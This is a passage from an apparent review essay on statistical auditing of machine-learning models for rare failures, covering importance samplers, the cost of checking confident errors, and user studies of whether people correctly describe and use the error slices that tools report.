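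At least 10% of a sampler's responses have to show the behaviour. The benchmark then scores how well the sampler covers the real examples and how realistic its own examples are. Both matter for importance sampling, because a sampler that leaves out some forms of a behaviour will usually underestimate how often that behaviour occurs. In Xun and colleagues' tests, samplers with better scores also gave more accurate estimates.

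None of the methods was faithful with few model calls. Writing a system prompt or steering the model's activations, as Angell and colleagues do, needed few calls but stopped improving after about 100,000. On one profanity task, the steered model produced mostly nonsense with swear words in it. Fine-tuning on real examples kept improving and caught up after about a million calls. But a million ordinary responses would contain about ten examples of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses, which is enough for a rough estimate without any sampler.

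Xun and colleagues also tested the methods on two behaviours that need a language model as the judge: encouraging suicide and claiming to have a physical body. Every method did worse on these than on the main benchmark, although the behaviours were not especially rare, at about 2 and 9 in 10,000. The responses were also much longer, which by itself worsens the scores.

### What confident errors would require

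In most of these studies, checking for a failure costs almost nothing:

| Study | Failure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | A crash or a fall | Simulator |
| Wu and Hilton | One particular token | Model output |
| Jones and colleagues | Mostly a fixed harmful sentence or a keyword | Model probabilities or text search |
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful, sycophantic or hallucinated responses | Judging model |
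| Eshra and colleagues | Overlong or repetitive responses | Counting |
| Xun and colleagues | Mostly text patterns | Text rules |

Software can only partly automate the detection of confident errors. It can discard every answer whose confidence is below the threshold, but an oracle, such as a pharmacist, must judge whether the remaining answers are correct. If a pharmacist took five minutes per answer, making as many checks as the humanoid estimate required (15,000, even after the 34-fold reduction) would take 1,250 hours.

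Using a model to judge the answers would cost less than using experts, but its wrong rejections can far outnumber the real failures. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the model wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000 correct answers, the estimated rate will be about 100 times too high. Experts would have to recheck the rejected answers, check a sample of the accepted ones, and weight the results in the same way.

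Software can compute the answers to some questions. For example, an auditor could build dose questions from a medicine, an age and a weight, and get the safe maximum from a published table. These questions would also help with RareTrap, which needs a graded measure of severity because a right-or-wrong score has no intermediate stages. The ratio of the stated dose to the safe maximum would provide that measure, so the search could move from slight overdoses to tenfold ones.

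Forecasts in the style of Jones and colleagues would need only one true answer per question, because the auditor can compare every repeated response with it. But they would have to concern severe errors that the evaluation hasn't yet produced. There would be nothing to forecast for ordinary confident errors, which are so common that a set of 1,000 questions will probably include some that the model gets wrong every time.

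The auditor would also need the distribution of real questions, or at least each category's share of them. One option is to choose which questions to label from a pool of logged ones. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this to estimate a model's overall error rate. In its experiments, an established importance-weighting method did no better than random selection, because the smaller model guiding the selection was often sure where the target model was not, which gave those questions huge weights. Grouping questions by the smaller model's uncertainty, and labelling more from the uncertain groups, reduced the number of labels needed by 23% on average.

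That is far less than the savings on crashes and falls, and the savings might be even smaller in a search for confident errors. Questions that the smaller model always answers the same way get relatively few labels, but these would include questions on which both models share a misconception. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) adds a running indication of the estimate's accuracy, which would help an auditor decide when to stop.

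To compare this rate with the error rate implied by the model's confidence, as the standardized discovery ratio does, the auditor should apply the same weights to both. In the dose example, if the model had been 90% confident in all 500 paediatric answers, we would expect 50 of them to be wrong. Those errors would contribute 1 in 100,000 to the overall rate, compared with the 6 in 100,000 observed.

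The largest unknown is whether weaker models make confident errors on the same kinds of questions as stronger ones. If they do, a predictor trained on an older model's errors could guide the labelling for a new one. To test this, a developer could take questions that already have reference answers, train the predictor on the older model's errors, use it to rank the questions for the new model, and label a random sample from the bottom of the ranking to see what the predictor missed. That sample would still include too few questions from a slice with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, unless someone already suspected the slice and added questions from it.

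## Whether people can use the slices that auditors report

A slice discovery method returns a group of examples. To fix the failure or warn users about it, someone usually has to describe the group in a statement such as "the model misses stop signs in snow". Most tests with planted failures don't check whether a person who looked at the group would describe the failure correctly. If the description is wrong, a company might delay a product in snowy regions, or retrain the model on snow, even though snow doesn't cause the failure.

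### The 2023 user study

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 15 computer science students with some training in machine learning could use reported slices. The model and algorithms it used are now old, but few later studies check people's conclusions as carefully.

The model was ResNet-18, a small network that detected objects in everyday photographs from COCO. Nobody had planted any failures. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), the researchers took four slices from Domino and four from PlaneSpot, two methods that cluster images by content and by the model's errors. They also made four groups of randomly chosen errors per object as a baseline. For each of 12 slices, a participant saw 20 photos with the errors marked and described one group of photos on which the model did badly. Three people described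 each slice, which gave 180 descriptions.

Johnson and colleagues then checked the descriptions:

1. CLIP, the network that compares images with text, ranked all photos of the object by how well they matched the description.
2. The researchers looked at the top 80 and kept up to 40 that really fitted, without knowing which algorithm had produced the slice or whether the model had been right.
3. They compared the model's accuracy on these photos with its accuracy on 100 typical photos of the object. A description counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower.

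They also repeated the check with a different comparison group and with a different way of retrieving the photos. The table shows the share of correct descriptions.

| Source of the slice | Main check | Compared with all photos of the object | Different retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

The order is the same in every column, but the rates vary so much that 73% isn't a reliable estimate of how often people are right. In the main check, only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The photos also came from the collection that the algorithms had searched, so the check was less independent than one using new photos.

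People found the algorithms' slices easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 photos, compared with 9 for random errors. But descriptions that fitted more photos were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 photos fitted, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for the two algorithms overall. The study was too small to rule out a weak relationship. Still, the result is a problem for methods that search for coherent slices, as Yu and colleagues do "for convenience of interpretation", because people can find a slice easy to describe and describe it incorrectly.

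People also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three people gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, such as one showing broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions differed.

Some later evaluations measure less. For example, *HiBug2* (2025) reports a user study in which four practitioners all preferred the new tool to its predecessor, but their preference doesn't show whether they drew correct conclusions from the new one.

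### The completeness problem

As with the earlier photos of zebras, a coherent slice can mislead because it leaves out similar examples that the model got right. Suppose an algorithm returns 20 photos of snowy roads in which a model missed the stop sign. A person concludes that snow is the cause. But the test set has 200 other snowy photos:

| | Photos | Signs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Reported slice | 20 | 0 |
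| Other snowy photos | 200 | 190 (95%) |
| All snowy photos | 220 | 190 (86%) |

If the model detects 86% of stop signs overall, it does no worse in snow. At that accuracy it misses about 30 signs in any 220 photos, so an algorithm that groups similar failures could build a slice of 20 around almost any common feature. The 20 failures may still share a real cause, such as snow stuck to the sign, but then "snowy roads" would be too broad a description.

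A case study in *VISLIX* (2025), which describes an interface for exploring slices, illustrates the risk. An expert searched for cars in snowy weather and adjusted a slider until the slice contained 5 false detections and 8 missed cars. The slice had a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which implies three correct detections. The expert inferred that snow, branches and low visibility can affect the model. This is plausible, but the slice's scores depend on where the expert set the slider, so they don't measure how well the model detects cars in snow overall.

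Reports of misplaced confidence need the same check. If the model's average confidence on all 220 snowy photos is 86%, it matches the model's accuracy on those photos, even if the two are far apart on the 20 reported photos.

### Collecting every example that fits

The solution is to collect all the examples that fit a description, including those the model got right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) calls this semantic slicing and presents SemSlicer, a tool that does it for text. SemSlicer turns a user's criterion, such as "Muslim", into a yes-or-no question. In the most accurate automatic version, GPT-4 Turbo answers the question for eight sample texts, and a smaller model uses these as examples when it labels the whole dataset. A keyword search misses too many of the relevant texts. The word "location" appeared in only 6% of the hotel reviews about location,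 and a longer list of search terms found only 65%.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose members were already labelled. They measured F1, which combines the share of collected texts that belong in the slice with the share of the slice's texts that SemSlicer collected.

| Dataset | Prevalence of slices | F1, automatic | F1, with a person editing the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech tests | 12–15% | 85% | 89% |
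| Hotel reviews | 6–25% | 79% | 85% |
| Product reviews | 5–61% | 67% | 74% |
| Online comments | 0.5–3% | 57% | 59% |

The rarest slices had the lowest scores, but rarity wasn't the only reason for low scores. With a person's help, the tool scored 86% on comments about Jewish people, which made up 0.5% of the data, and 11% on comments about men, which made up 2.5%. Some of the labels were also wrong. The researchers examined 40 apparent false matches from four slices that had many, and judged that 24 did belong in their slices.

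These slices were accurate enough to test hypotheses. The automatic version identified all seven slices on which the classifiers were significantly less accurate, with one false alarm. Processing 6,000 comments took about 14 minutes and cost $1.70. Crowdworkers would have cost an estimated $432. The models used are now outdated, so a current version would probably be more accurate.

Seeing the full slice can also change what a user wants to look for. One researcher used SemSlicer to find texts about gender, got many that merely contained gendered pronouns, and realised they were actually interested in power imbalance.

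### Naming and testing slices with language models

A language model can also write the description. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, give the model 15 examples from inside a region and five from outside. Their algorithm then finds the outside example that best matches the draft description and the inside example that matches it least, and asks the model to revise the draft. For a region of night-time highways without cars, the first draft didn't mention the missing cars, because image captions rarely list what is absent. A counterexample showing a busy city street led to a better description.

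Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested such descriptions against known weaknesses. They took school maths problems labelled by skill and exam questions labelled by subject, and used groups that a model got wrong at least a third of the time as the known weaknesses. A judging model rated how well each method's descriptions matched these groups, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking for patterns scored between 2.9 and 4.5, while Mozannar and colleagues' method scored between 2.4 and 3.1. Stringham and colleagues found that descriptions rated 3 often left out something essential. The score counts only the best match for each known weakness, so descriptions of false weaknesses don't lower it.

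Each description therefore needs its own test. *GH-ESD* proposes one for objects in images. It scores how strongly each object fits a description, and accepts the description only if errors become more common as the fit improves. The test includes objects the model got right, so it directly addresses the completeness problem.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) tests a fixed list of slice descriptions. Its procedure, JANUS, compares error rates inside and outside each slice on half of the data. It keeps only gaps larger than shuffled labels would usually produce, then rechecks them on the other half. On 160 table-lookup questions, it confirmed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had a much higher error rate when a question needed a long chain of lookups (65% against 7.5%). It confirmed nothing on samples from two public benchmarks, although a slice-search method had reported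 a group with a 93% error rate in one of them. In a variant of the procedure, the most promising gap on that benchmark shrank from 36 points on the first half of the data to 5 on the second.

These samples had only 115 to 160 questions. In simulations with samples of that size, JANUS confirmed a true 15-point gap less than 10% of the time, so it could have missed real weaknesses in the benchmarks.

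### Whether descriptions help users

A correct description is useful only if people can apply it. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) describes an early test in which people studied nine examples, wrote their own rules for when to trust an AI, and then answered questions with its help. Mozannar and colleagues simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others, because they had found only a few small regions of error in a real model. Even so, they report that only half of the participants described the regions accurately. Those who did scored 62.8 on the final questions, against 53.5 for the rest and 57.6 for people with no training. The higher score may arise because more capable participants were better at both describing the regions and answering the questions.

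Mozannar and colleagues gave people ready-made descriptions instead. When people looked for traffic lights in blurred photos with an AI's help, training raised their accuracy from 77.2% to 82.6%. When they answered exam questions with GPT-3.5's help, training made no difference (75.0% without it and 74.4% with it).

Stringham and colleagues argue that accuracy is the wrong measure, because someone may know that the AI is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it. They repeated the exam study with 20 people and asked participants only whether they would use the AI for each question. After training, 18 of the 20 made better choices. The evidence is limited because the study had no untrained control group and people saw the same questions twice.

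Their judgement also got worse on some subjects, falling from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think people applied descriptions to the wrong questions, in which case even a correct description can cause new mistakes.

These studies tested whether people could identify where a model was wrong, not where its confidence was too high. Mozannar and colleagues suspect that training didn't help on the exam questions partly because GPT-3.5's explanations often already expressed uncertainty.

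### Descriptions of rare slices

Teaching favours common failures because people can remember only a few rules. Stringham and colleagues look for patterns that account for a large share of all errors, though they accept lower thresholds when the stakes are high. Suppose 60 of a model's 100,000 errors are on paediatric doses. That slice accounts for 0.06% of the errors, compared with 11.2% for the one pattern they found for GPT-4o on the maths problems.

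Rare slices are also hard to check. Johnson and colleagues excluded 44 of their 180 descriptions because they couldn't find 15 matching photos for each one, so their success rates are weak evidence about descriptions of rare failures.

As the earlier label counts showed, checking a rare slice takes far fewer labels if the auditor collects matching examples directly instead of sampling at random. Semantic slicing could collect them, but false matches are a serious problem when the slice is rare. At SemSlicer's reported cost and speed, searching a million questions for 100 about paediatric doses would cost roughly $280 and take about 37 hours. If the model doing the search wrongly accepted 1% of the other questions, it would return about 10,000 false matches along with the 100 real ones. Unless a stronger model or a person filtered out the false matches, the audited model's accuracy on them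 would hide its failure on the real ones.

Several descriptions may fit a slice even when the user can see every example in it. Three wrong answers about liquid paracetamol for toddlers could point to a weakness with children, with liquid medicines or with doses based on weight. An auditor can test these explanations by writing new questions, such as some about liquid medicines for adults and others about tablets for children. Johnson and colleagues similarly suggest that tools should retrieve examples that contradict a user's hypothesis, since most tools retrieve examples similar to those that support it.

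### When a slice needs no name

Software can use a slice that nobody can describe, as long as it can tell whether a new input belongs to the slice. If the input does, the software can lower the model's confidence or send the input to a person. MCGrad lowers confidence in this way without reporting a slice.

Sending inputs to a person helps only if that person does better than the model on them. In Mozannar and colleagues' exam study, people working alone were right 52.8% of the time and GPT-3.5 was right 72.9% of the time, so handing over questions would have helped only where the model was unusually weak. Letting users decide when to rely on the model may not work either. People who were shown recommendations about when to rely on GPT-3.5, without training, were less accurate (69.8% against 75.0%), although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

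An unnamed slice is also likely to be too broad when the failure is rare. Suppose an auditor flags 10,000 of a million answers, including 80 of the 100 about paediatric doses. A pharmacist who spent five minutes on each flagged answer would need more than 800 hours to check them all. If someone recognised that the dangerous errors concerned paediatric doses, the system could send the pharmacist only the 100 answers on that topic, which would take about eight hours to check.
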